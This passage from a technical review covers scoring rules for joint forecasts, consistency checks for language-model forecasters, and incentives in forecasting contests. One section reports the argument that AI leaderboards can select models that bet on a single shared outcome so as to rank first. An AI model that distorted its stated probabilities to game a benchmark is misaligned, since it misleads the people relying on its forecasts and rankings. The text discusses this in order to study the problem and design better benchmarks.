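| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.250 | 0.188 |

GPT-4o did only slightly better than someone who said 25% every time. If Claude had multiplied its separate forecasts, it would have scored about 0.12, assuming its errors on the two questions were unrelated. So the models' main problem was probably turning two probabilities into four, which is more basic than judging correlations.

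Karger and colleagues point out that assuming independence puts the human forecasters at a disadvantage, since people could have allowed for the links between events. That makes the models' result look even worse, but it also means the comparison doesn't measure how well people understand dependence.

It may not measure much of the models' understanding either. Karger and colleagues note that a record high for the S&P 500 stock index is only weakly related to Spain winning the World Cup, but strongly related to whether the US enters a recession. The benchmark drew its pairs from millions of possible ones without selecting for a strong link, so many were probably more like the World Cup pair. For those pairs, multiplying the two events' probabilities is nearly the best way to forecast them together.

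In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Wen, Osband and colleagues argued that testing a machine-learning model on one input at a time isn't enough when decisions depend on several predictions together. But inputs chosen at random often have too little in common for a joint score to distinguish good models from bad ones. The group later picked two inputs at random and drew repeatedly from that pair, so that what a model learned from one answer would matter for the next. Similarly, a forecasting benchmark could use pairs of questions whose outcomes plausibly share a cause.

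Combination questions also make a round look larger than it is. Questions from databases have eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so each pair requires 32 forecasts. The organisers' conference slides, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), give a total of about 11,250 forecasts per round, 8,000 of them from 250 pairs. The 32 forecasts for a pair all depend on the same two data series.

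The benchmark seems to have since dropped these questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the autumn 2025 version as having 500 questions per round, none of them combinations. The models in the table date from 2024, so their results are poor evidence of what current models can do.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

An analyst can't compute a joint score until the outcomes are known, but can check immediately whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models about related events in separate queries and tested whether the answers obeyed the rules of probability. Two of their ten checks come from the chain rule. The simpler one tests whether the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of a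 second event given the first, equals the probability of both.

To measure how far a forecaster is from consistency, Paleka and colleagues treat the answers as prices set by a market maker like Hanson's, and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For this check, the profit is

V = −2 ln[√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))],

which is zero exactly when c = ab. Suppose a model gives the governing party a 60% chance of winning and a policy a 90% chance if it does. The chance of both should be 54%. If the model says 40%, the guaranteed profit is 0.020, which fails the check because it exceeds the threshold of 0.01. An answer of 45% gives 0.008 and passes. The threshold is about as strict as failing a model that gives the Democrats and Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

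OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 41% of the sets built from questions on forecasting sites and 66% of those built from news articles. On the three-event version, it failed on 30% and 54%, respectively. It was one of the best reasoning models when Paleka and colleagues ran the tests, but models have improved a lot since.

Models that violated the two-event chain rule more also tended to forecast less accurately. Across the models, the correlation between these violations and the Brier score was 0.92 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For the simplest check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. This may be partly because a forecaster can pass the simple check by answering 50% to everything. Those answers fail the chain-rule check, since two 50% probabilities multiply to 25%, not 50%.

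Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the correlation. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated less strongly with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38). But the comparison includes only about a dozen forecasters, and several are the same model with different prompts. The highest correlation is also likely to be partly luck, because there were ten checks to choose from.

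A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about how the events depend on each other. In the two-event example, the forecaster who wrongly assumes independence gives 50% for the first event, 50% for the second given the first, and 25% for both. These probabilities are consistent, so no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against them.

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit on some of the checks, not including the chain rule. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but it didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their Brier score. Consistency checks are therefore most useful as a warning sign, especially for questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built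 from questions about events up to 2028.

Models' probabilities look more consistent when estimated from their internal states than when taken from their stated forecasts. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of 12 models to estimate how strongly each model believed a statement, both alone and given another statement. The probabilities were rarely exactly consistent, but the adjustments needed to make them so were small, with medians between 0.015 and 0.062 in three subject areas.

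This test is weaker than the chain-rule check because it doesn't include a separate probability for both statements being true. Many joint distributions can fit the remaining numbers. The statements were also about established facts, such as which country a city is in, so the results don't show whether a model can judge how future events are linked.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests models on forecasts of stock returns. The models see past returns and give probabilities that each asset's return will fall in a certain range on the next trading day, and that two assets' returns will fall in particular ranges on the same day. Some versions of the test cover several events in one query, up to a full panel of fourteen, and others cover returns several years ahead. Assets in the same market have obvious common causes, so these questions suit a joint score better than random pairs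 do. An analyst could score the next-day forecasts almost immediately and repeat the test on many days, although a market shock that lasts for weeks would still link results from different days.

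## Scoring a joint forecast of several numbers

Numerical quantities, such as tomorrow's temperatures in neighbouring towns, can also be correlated because they share causes. Forecasters usually submit a joint forecast of such quantities as a set of simulated draws, each with one value for every quantity.

### The score for a single number

The usual score for one number is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. A temperature forecast gives a probability that the temperature will stay at or below any threshold we choose, and each of those probabilities has a Brier score. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

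CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula uses distances:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. On its own it would reward forecasters for hiding their uncertainty, and the second term corrects for that. The CRPS is strictly proper for any forecast with a finite average.

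Suppose a forecaster submits three draws, 14, 16 and 21 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 17. The draws miss by 3, 1 and 4 degrees, or 2.67 on average. The distances between draws are 2, 5 and 7, which average 3.11 over all nine ordered pairs, including each draw paired with itself. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average distance, or 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11 degrees. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give this formula and a faster version that sorts the draws first.

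The formula scores the three draws as if they were the whole forecast, which penalises people who submit few draws. A perfect forecaster who submits m draws has an expected score 1/m worse than one who submits the full distribution, so with ten draws the expected score is 10% worse. Leaving out the pairs that match a draw with itself removes this penalty.

An organiser can score a forecast of several numbers by adding up the CRPS for each number. The sum is proper, but like a sum of Brier scores, it depends only on the marginal forecasts.

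### Four scores for a joint forecast

The energy score extends the CRPS to several numbers by measuring distance in a space with one dimension for each number:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

X, X′ and y are now lists of numbers, and ‖X − y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The calculation from draws is the same as before, and the score is strictly proper if the average distance is finite. The score depends on the units, so a quantity that varies by thousands will dominate one that varies by tenths unless the organiser rescales them. The main complaint is that the score hardly changes when a forecaster gets the correlations wrong.

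Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 to deal with that complaint. It compares the forecast gap between each pair of components with the actual gap:

VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)².

The organiser chooses the weights w and the power p, which is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. If the forecast is a set of simulated draws, the expected gap is the average over the draws. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because two different forecasts can have the same expected gaps. For example, a forecast that is five degrees too warm in every town gets the same score as one with the right temperatures.

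The variogram score can also miss a common cause. Suppose a regional weather system contributes a variance of 0.5 to the temperature in each of two towns, and independent local conditions contribute another 0.5. Each temperature then has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A forecaster who leaves out the regional system would forecast two independent temperatures, each with a variance of 0.5. The regional system moves both temperatures equally, so the difference between them has the same distribution with or without it, and this forecast gets the same variogram score as the correct one for every p. The CRPS for each town would reveal the mistake, because the forecast variances are too small.

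The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ:

DSS = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises widely spread forecasts. The second penalises forecasts whose mean is far from the outcome, with distance measured relative to the forecast's variances and correlations. To compute the score from draws, the organiser estimates μ and Σ from them, which requires more draws than there are components. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it is the same for any two forecasts with the same means, variances and correlations, even if one has a single peak and the other has two.

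The multivariate log score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's joint probability density and y is the outcome. It is the counterpart of the joint log score for events. It is strictly proper, so in principle it can detect any error in the forecast, but simulated draws don't come with a density. Jordan and colleagues warn that a density estimated from draws is fragile when the outcome falls in the tail of the forecast, because the score then depends heavily on how much the analyst smooths the draws. If the model has a known density for each setting of its parameters, averaging those densities over the simulated parameters is usually better.

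### Missing a correlation of 0.5

Suppose again that the two temperatures each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and now also that they are jointly normal. A forecaster gets everything right except the correlation, which they put at zero. The CRPS for each town is the same as for a perfect forecast.

The expected penalty on the log score is −½ ln(1 − 0.5²) = 0.144. The variogram score with p = 2, counting the pair once, uses the squared gap between the towns, which has a true mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The perfect forecast has the correct mean of 1, so its expected score is the variance, 2. The forecaster who assumes no correlation expects a squared gap of 2, and this error of 1 adds 1² to the expected score, making it 3.

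The last column below gives roughly how many independent outcomes a test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Score | Perfect forecast | Zero correlation | Increase | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.69 | 2.84 | 5% | 95 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 1.71 | 2.00 | 17% | 95 |
| Energy | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.9% | 130 |
| Variogram, p = 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 63 |

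The percentage increase is a poor guide to how useful a score is. For normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the log score minus a constant, so the two always rank forecasters the same way, yet the Dawid–Sebastiani score rises by 17% and the log score by 5%. The energy score rises by less than 1%, but the difference between the two forecasters' energy scores also varies little from one outcome to the next, so the test needs only about a third more outcomes than with the log score.

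The variogram score does best here because the true correlation is positive. If the correlation were −0.5, the squared gap would be three times as variable, and the variogram score would need about 565 outcomes. The figures for the other three scores wouldn't change.

A small percentage difference in score matters if forecasters submit different numbers of draws. With the first formula for draws, a perfect forecaster who submits 100 of them has an energy score about 1% worse than one who submits the full distribution. This penalty is slightly larger than the one for missing the correlation altogether.

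### The dispute over the energy score

The energy score's poor reputation goes back to a 2013 simulation by Pinson and Tastu, who forecast two normally distributed numbers and measured the percentage by which a wrong forecast raised the score. In their worst case, the forecaster assumed zero correlation when the true correlation was perfect, and the energy score rose by only 7%, according to Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. Pinson and Tastu concluded that the score detects errors in the mean but is less sensitive to errors in the variance and especially the correlation.

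Scheuerer and Hamill reached a similar conclusion with five and fifteen numbers, drawn from normal or Poisson distributions. When they compared average scores, only the variogram score with p = 0.5 ranked the forecasts without mistakes.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, reran Pinson and Tastu's simulation with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast, and again found small percentage changes in the energy score. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast was 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 175%. But the three scores were nearly equal at detecting wrong correlations in Diebold–Mariano tests, which divide the average score difference by its standard error. With a true correlation of zero, the Dawid–Sebastiani score gave a test statistic of about 4 or more for forecast correlations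 of 0.4 and above or −0.4 and below. The energy score reached that level at 0.4 and −0.5, and the variogram score at 0.6 and −0.5.

In a second simulation, Ziel and Berk set the true correlation at 0.71 and compared six kinds of error, each sized to have the same expected penalty on the log score. Over 256 outcomes, the average test statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the energy score and 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score couldn't detect an equal shift in both means.

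The Dawid–Sebastiani score had an advantage in these tests because the data were normal. Ziel and Berk removed this advantage in a third simulation, modelled on household electricity use, in which a spike occurs in exactly one of three hours. One of the wrong forecasts was a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. The Dawid–Sebastiani score could not distinguish this forecast from the true distribution, but the energy score could with only 32 outcomes.

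Alexander and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted eight models to daily data on exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each set. They treated each model in turn as the truth and simulated 5,000 outcomes from it on each test date. They counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. With one of the models as the truth, this happened 31% to 32% of the time for the variogram score with p = 0.5, around 40% for the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and 50% to 54% for the variogram score with p = 2.

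This is good evidence against p = 2 for financial data, where a few extreme days can dominate a squared gap, but weaker evidence against the energy score. The eight models differed in their marginal distributions as well as their correlations, so the study didn't isolate errors in the correlations. Also, a score can often rank the wrong model slightly ahead and still rank the right one clearly ahead on average.

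Alexander and colleagues also used a version of Pinson and Tastu's measure, which divides the models' average score by the true model's. This ratio averaged 1.23 for the energy score. For the variogram score, it averaged 2.79 when p was 0.5, 5.30 when p was 1 and 78.13 when p was 2. The variogram score with p = 2 therefore looked by far the most sensitive, even though it made the most mistakes. They concluded that a high value on this measure is useful only alongside a low error rate.

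Ziel and Berk have the better argument for forecasts of two or three numbers. Testing for a weak correlation between two normal variables takes only about 23% more outcomes with the energy score than with the log score. Their results don't settle what happens with hundreds of numbers, and most of the scores they tried became less sensitive when they went from three numbers to nine.

### How many draws, numbers and outcomes

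Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested much larger problems in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They simulated 19 kinds of forecasting error, with 16 to 4,096 numbers to forecast and up to 16,384 draws. For each kind of error and each problem size, they adjusted the error so that the log score had an 80% chance of detecting it from 30 outcomes, then measured the other scores' chances of detecting it.

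The table gives some of the results, averaged over the problem sizes, with the most favourable number of draws for each. A useless score would detect an error 5% of the time by chance.

| Error | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means wrong | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| All variances wrong | 52–57% | 61–62% | 78–80% | 31–64% |
| Missing correlation between all numbers | 9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
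| Missing correlation within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One peak forecast instead of two | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The CRPS and the energy score detected errors in the mean as well as the log score did when there were at most 32 numbers and at least 1,024 draws. With fewer draws than numbers, their chance of detecting the error fell below 20%, and they needed about 300 outcomes to match the log score. Only the Dawid–Sebastiani score ever matched the log score at detecting missing positive correlations, and only with 32 numbers and 16,384 draws. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes to do so.

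Marcotte and colleagues point out that published comparisons of forecasting models often use five to seven outcomes and 100 to 1,000 draws for problems with thousands of numbers. They recommend many more of both. More outcomes always help, but more draws help only up to a limit.

A forecast that misses a strong common cause is easier to detect than these results suggest. Marcotte and colleagues kept the log score's chance of detecting the error at 80%, so they had to shrink the missing correlation as the number of variables grew, from 0.21 with 16 numbers to 0.036 with 128 and 0.0012 with 4,096. Most of the test therefore measures whether a score can detect a very faint correlation. If a forecaster overlooks a correlation of 0.2 among a hundred normal variables but gets their variances right, the variogram score with p = 2 needs only about ten outcomes to detect the error.

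The energy score is weak at detecting missed correlations when a forecast covers many numbers. It is proportional to the average CRPS over all directions, where a direction is a weighted sum of the numbers whose squared weights add up to 1. Suppose a hundred numbers each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. In most directions, some weights are positive and others negative, so the effect of a shared cause largely cancels out. In about 95% of directions, the true variance is between 0.8 and 1.6, not far from the 1 that an independent forecast implies. The direction that weights all the numbers equally has a variance of 20.8, but it is only one of the infinitely many directions in the average.

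The number of draws also affects how well a score detects errors. In Ziel and Berk's simulation of the electricity spike, the energy score needed far more than 16 draws to reach its full sensitivity to most of the errors. It needed about 1,000 for some, and even 16,384 may not have been enough for the hardest ones. The variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32.

### Scoring summaries

An organiser who knows in advance which direction matters can score it directly. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes a general way to do this. The organiser chooses a summary, such as the total, the maximum or the difference between two components, and calculates it for every draw and for the outcome. A proper score for one number, such as the CRPS, then compares the outcome's summary with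 the draws' summaries.

Applying a proper score to the forecast of a summary, such as the total, gives a proper score for the joint forecast, because a forecaster with the correct joint distribution also has the correct distribution of the summary. This score is usually not strictly proper, since many joint forecasts imply the same distribution for the total. The organiser can combine several such scores in a weighted sum, which is proper as long as no weight is negative. The sum is strictly proper if, in addition, at least one of the scores with a positive weight is strictly proper.

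For the hundred numbers with a correlation of 0.2, the total has a standard deviation of 45.6. A forecaster who assumes independence puts it at 10. The expected CRPS of the total is 25.7 for a perfect forecast and 31.6 for the forecast that assumes independence. By the same rough calculation as before, a test needs about 20 outcomes to detect the difference, close to the 17 needed with the full log score. The variogram score needs even fewer, but it can't detect a forecaster who leaves out the shared cause altogether. That forecaster's standard deviation for the total is even further from the truth, so the CRPS of the total does detect the error.

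The variogram score fits this scheme. It takes the gap between each pair of numbers as a summary, scores the forecast average of that gap by squared error, and adds up the results. Pic and colleagues prove that a large family of scores, including the CRPS, also breaks down into squared errors of summaries. But nobody chose those summaries for a purpose, so a poor total score is hard to interpret.

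Pic and colleagues tried several combinations on simulated maps with 400 grid points and 500 outcomes. The correlation between points faded with distance. Of four wrong forecasts, two made it fade too quickly or too slowly, and two made the map too rough or too smooth. The energy score of the whole map didn't significantly detect the errors in smoothness. Energy scores for small square patches, averaged over the map, detected all four errors, because nearby points were the most strongly correlated and the patches left out the noise from distant pairs.

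The variogram score was more sensitive than the patches, and a score based on contrasts between four neighbouring points was better still. But a score that uses only neighbouring points would miss an error in how distant points are related, so the organiser has to know roughly where the important dependence is before choosing a summary.

Scoring flood forecasts only on days when floods occurred rewards people who always predict floods. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) suggests transforming the values instead. For example, an organiser who cares about rainfall above 25 mm can replace every smaller value with 25, in both the draws and the outcome, and then calculate the energy or variogram score. Outcomes of 12, 30 and 45 mm at three sites become 25, 30 and 45. The score still penalises false alarms, so it remains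 proper. The transformation can also depend on all the sites together, which helps when moderate rain in several places causes a flood that could not have been predicted from any single site.

### Choosing a score for a purpose

The organiser should choose the main score to suit the decision that the forecast will inform. If an electricity company needs to know how much power a region will use, the natural choice is the CRPS of the total. For a builder of flood defences, it might be the CRPS of the highest water level. If people will use the forecast for many unforeseen purposes, a strictly proper score is safer: the log score if forecasters can supply a density, or the energy score if they submit draws. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is a reasonable substitute when the distributions are close to normal and there are many more draws than numbers being forecast.

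The variogram score requires components in comparable units, because the difference between an inflation rate and a stock price is meaningless. A power of 0.5 is a sensible default for data with extreme values. Since the score can't detect an error that shifts every component by the same amount, the organiser should always report the CRPS of each component as well.

Marcotte and colleagues give an example in which relying on one score would be expensive. The operator of a network of solar plants has to choose which 50 to run and how much power to promise for each period, and pays a heavy fine for any shortfall. The researchers fitted a model to real solar power data and treated the model as the truth, then introduced three errors into the forecasts. The table shows the profit lost to each error and each score's chance of detecting it with 30 outcomes and 100 draws.

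| Error | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The energy score is the only strictly proper score of the three, yet it usually missed the most expensive error. The log score detected all three errors, but many forecasting models can't supply it. An operator without the log score would need at least the CRPS and one of the joint scores.

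Even for a single number, different scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Pic and colleagues built four wrong forecasts with almost the same CRPS. One with fat tails was the best at predicting the level that outcomes stay below 75% of the time. A forecast with the wrong mean was the best at predicting the 95% level, apparently because its correct variance made up for the bias there. Someone who cared about one of those levels could not have identified the best forecast for it from CRPS alone.

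Reporting several scores also gives people more chances to find one that favours their model. The organiser can prevent this by naming the main score before the outcomes are known and publishing the others as diagnostics, each with its standard error.

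## Why contests reward betting on the shared cause

A proper score rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters want the best expected score. Someone competing for first place wants to beat everyone else. The margin doesn't matter to them, and neither does how badly the same forecasts would have scored if events had gone the other way.

Suppose an election is a 50/50 race and a tournament asks many questions that depend on the result. If party A wins, each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes. If it loses, each has a 10% chance. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that party A will win and answers 90% on every question. The gambler scores about 0.09 if party A wins and about 0.73 if it loses, for an average of 0.41.

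If the other nine contestants are honest, they all score 0.25, and the gambler beats them whenever party A wins, which gives the gambler a 50% chance of first place. If all ten were honest, they would tie and draw lots for the prize, so each would have a 10% chance. A second gambler would do best to bet on party B. Then no honest forecaster can win, because one of the two gamblers always scores about 0.09.

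The bet doesn't have to be large. If everyone else honestly forecasts 50%, a forecaster who says 51% on every question wins the contest when more than 50.5% of the questions resolve yes, which is practically certain if party A wins. Saying 51% instead of 50% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. Competition between gamblers pushes their forecasts further from 50%, because if party A wins, the gambler closest to 90% usually wins the contest.

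If the questions were independent, adding more of them would eventually stop exaggerated forecasts from beating honest ones. With 100 separate coin tosses, a forecaster who said 90% for every toss would beat the honest forecasters about once in 60,000 tournaments. One who said 51% would win 46% of the time with 100 tosses, 16% with 10,000, and less than 0.1% with 100,000. When all the questions depend on one election, the chance of winning by exaggerating stays at about 50% regardless of the number of questions.

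*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single event. A forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and knows that the only rival will forecast 90%. If the forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. They can raise their estimated chance of winning to 80% by forecasting above 90%, because they then win if the event happens.

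Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle, modelled the other entries as well as the games and "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", as Witkowski and colleagues report. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured the answers to "maximize my probability of winning". This winner estimated the probability that a set of predictions would be accurate, then divided it by the number of competitors making similar ones.

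The best forecaster may have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this forecaster can sometimes improve the chance of winning by giving more moderate forecasts, however many events there are. It also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's ability and about the outcomes.

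### How a leaderboard can select gamblers

Paleka and colleagues argue that AI benchmarks can reward the same behaviour. A good model answering questions about 2025 as if it were September 2024 would estimate each probability under both possible election results and average the two estimates. A model built to top the leaderboard should instead treat one result as certain. It could choose the more likely result or the one that would make the other questions easier to predict.

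This can happen unintentionally. If an organiser tests many models with different biases, one whose bias happens to match the outcome is likely to come first. Suppose nine models have the correct probabilities for every question given either election result, but put party A's chance of winning at 30%, 35% and so on up to 70%. Their forecasts on each question then range from 34% to 66%. If party A wins, the model that forecast 66% comes first with a score of about 0.15, although its expected score before the election was 0.28, tied for the worst of the nine. If party A loses, the model that forecast 34% comes first, and its expected score was equally bad. The model with the correct probability for the election comes fifth either way.

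Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. A hidden fair coin decides whether every visible coin flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third always says 1/2, which is the correct marginal forecast. The expected log score per flip (lower is better) is 0.64 for the forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly, 0.69 for the one who says 1/2, and 0.87 for the one who guessed wrong. The forecaster who says 1/2 wins about 14% of the time with ten flips, about 4% with a hundred, and almost never with a thousand.

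It is unclear whether current AI forecasters bet on the shared cause in this way, because models aren't very consistent from one question to the next. A model that implicitly assumes one winner in some answers and the other winner in others isn't making a single large bet. But the example with nine models suggests that a leaderboard can reward even a modest average lean toward one winner, if the questions share a cause and the other models lean less.

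### Luck and strategy without a shared cause

Contests can favour the wrong forecasters even when the questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest between a perfect forecaster and 30 others, with five questions that each asked for a probability distribution over a number. When the perfect forecaster reported the true distributions, it finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%. The gains may be slightly overstated, because they are the best results from many noisy simulations. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helped much less.

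They also simulated ten yes-or-no questions. The most successful group was skilled forecasters who randomly changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. These forecasters reached the top five more often than equally skilled honest ones, and so did unskilled forecasters who got lucky.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) found a similar effect even when contestants did not act strategically. In a simulated tournament, 300 contestants answered 100 independent questions. Their typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

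The best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Suppose a contest has 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving yes. A perfect forecaster's total Brier score is 25, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random on each question has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With many such contestants, some will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

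A shared cause makes this much worse. If all the questions depend on our election, someone who forecasts 60% on every question also has an expected total of 26, but beats the perfect forecaster half the time.

Aldous points out that the simulation assumes contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. The result also depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When errors ranged from 15 to 45 points instead, the more accurate forecasters won more often, though not as often as one might expect.

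### Paying by score or by lottery

An organiser can restore the incentive to be honest by paying each forecaster according to their own score. Each forecaster's total is still a sum of proper scores, so this works however the questions are correlated. But Witkowski and colleagues note that one large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer than many small payments.

Splitting a fixed prize in proportion to scores can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Witkowski and colleagues consider two forecasters and one event, with each forecaster's share proportional to 1 minus their Brier score. If one reports 100% and the other believes 50%, the second expects 71% of the prize by reporting 50% and 74% by reporting 80%. The share is not a proper score because it depends on the total of both scores, which changes with the outcome.

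Witkowski and colleagues solve this with a lottery called ELF. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser then adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's average score and the average of everyone else's, where the score is again 1 minus the Brier score. Forecasters can't change the part that depends on other people's scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by reporting their honest forecasts, however the questions are correlated.

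Against nine honest forecasters, the election gambler's chance of winning under ELF falls from 10% to 8.4%. That is a weak incentive, and the lottery is also bad at finding the best forecaster. In a field of n forecasters, nobody can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2% chance.

A variant called I-ELF holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster. It also gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs if they think the questions are independent. With the election questions, though, the gambler has a slightly better chance in every lottery if party A wins, so with enough questions the gambler again takes the prize half the time.

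Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must choose its winner partly at random if honesty is always to be strictly better than every alternative. Under a fixed rule, some different forecasts must win in exactly the same circumstances, because there are infinitely many possible forecasts but only finitely many combinations of outcomes. They also prove that no contest, even a random one, can reliably find the best forecaster under every possible pattern of correlation, because if all the questions have the same answer, there is only one event on which to judge the forecasters.

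Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries, but warn that forecasters may value a high rank more than the prize, and suggest keeping the winners anonymous. Anonymity would defeat the purpose of a public AI leaderboard, because the ranking is the reward.

### Several test periods

Under Paleka and colleagues' remedy of separate test periods, a gambler has to guess several elections. Suppose each period has its own 50/50 election and so many questions that only the election results matter. In each period, the gambler bets on one party by moving every forecast from 50% towards the answer expected if that party wins. The table shows how often the gambler beats a field of honest forecasters, with columns for the gambler's forecast when betting on party A.

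| Elections | 90% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 21 | 1% | 9% | 33% |

As a contest covers more separate periods, large bets on the shared cause soon stop improving a forecaster's chance of winning, but small ones keep helping for a long time. A forecaster who says 70% needs to guess only two elections out of three correctly to beat one who says 50%. Separate periods therefore limit how far a gambler will distort the forecasts, but don't remove the incentive. The limit is still useful, because saying 55% when the true chance is 50% worsens the expected score by only 0.0025.

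AI models are hard to test over enough periods. A fair test on past events can only use questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, and Paleka and colleagues show that the time between cutoff and release has been shrinking.

### Multiplicative weights and block correlation

Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, study a lottery that can favour good forecasters more strongly than ELF. Under the multiplicative-weights rule, a forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

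exp(−η × total Brier score).

The organiser chooses η. If it is near zero, everyone has almost the same chance. If it is large, the best score almost always wins and the incentive to gamble returns. For a gambler facing nine honest forecasters on 100 election questions, the chances are:

| η | Party A wins | Party A loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 35.5% | 0.1% | 17.8% |
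| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An honest forecaster would have a 10% chance of winning, so this gamble improves a forecaster's chance when η is 0.1 but not when it is 0.01. With 1,000 questions about the same election, every total score is ten times as large, so the gamble also helps when η is 0.01. To keep forecasters honest, the organiser has to reduce η as more questions share a cause.

Frongillo and colleagues measure this sharing with **block correlation**, which has two parameters, b and c. Each question has a block of at most b questions, including itself, that can be related in any way. Learning the answers to all the questions outside the block must change the question's probability by less than c. If questions come in independent groups of ten, for example, b is 10 and c can be arbitrarily small. Blocks can overlap, and question A can be in question B's block without B being in A's.

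Their main theorem covers n forecasters. With η = ε/(80b), the rule picks someone whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, if c is ε/20 and the number of questions is at least

400b² ln(8n/δ)/ε².

Here ε is a difference in expected Brier score. Forecasters may still report something slightly different from what they believe, but a forecaster whose answer differs from their true belief by more than ε/10 could always do better with another answer.

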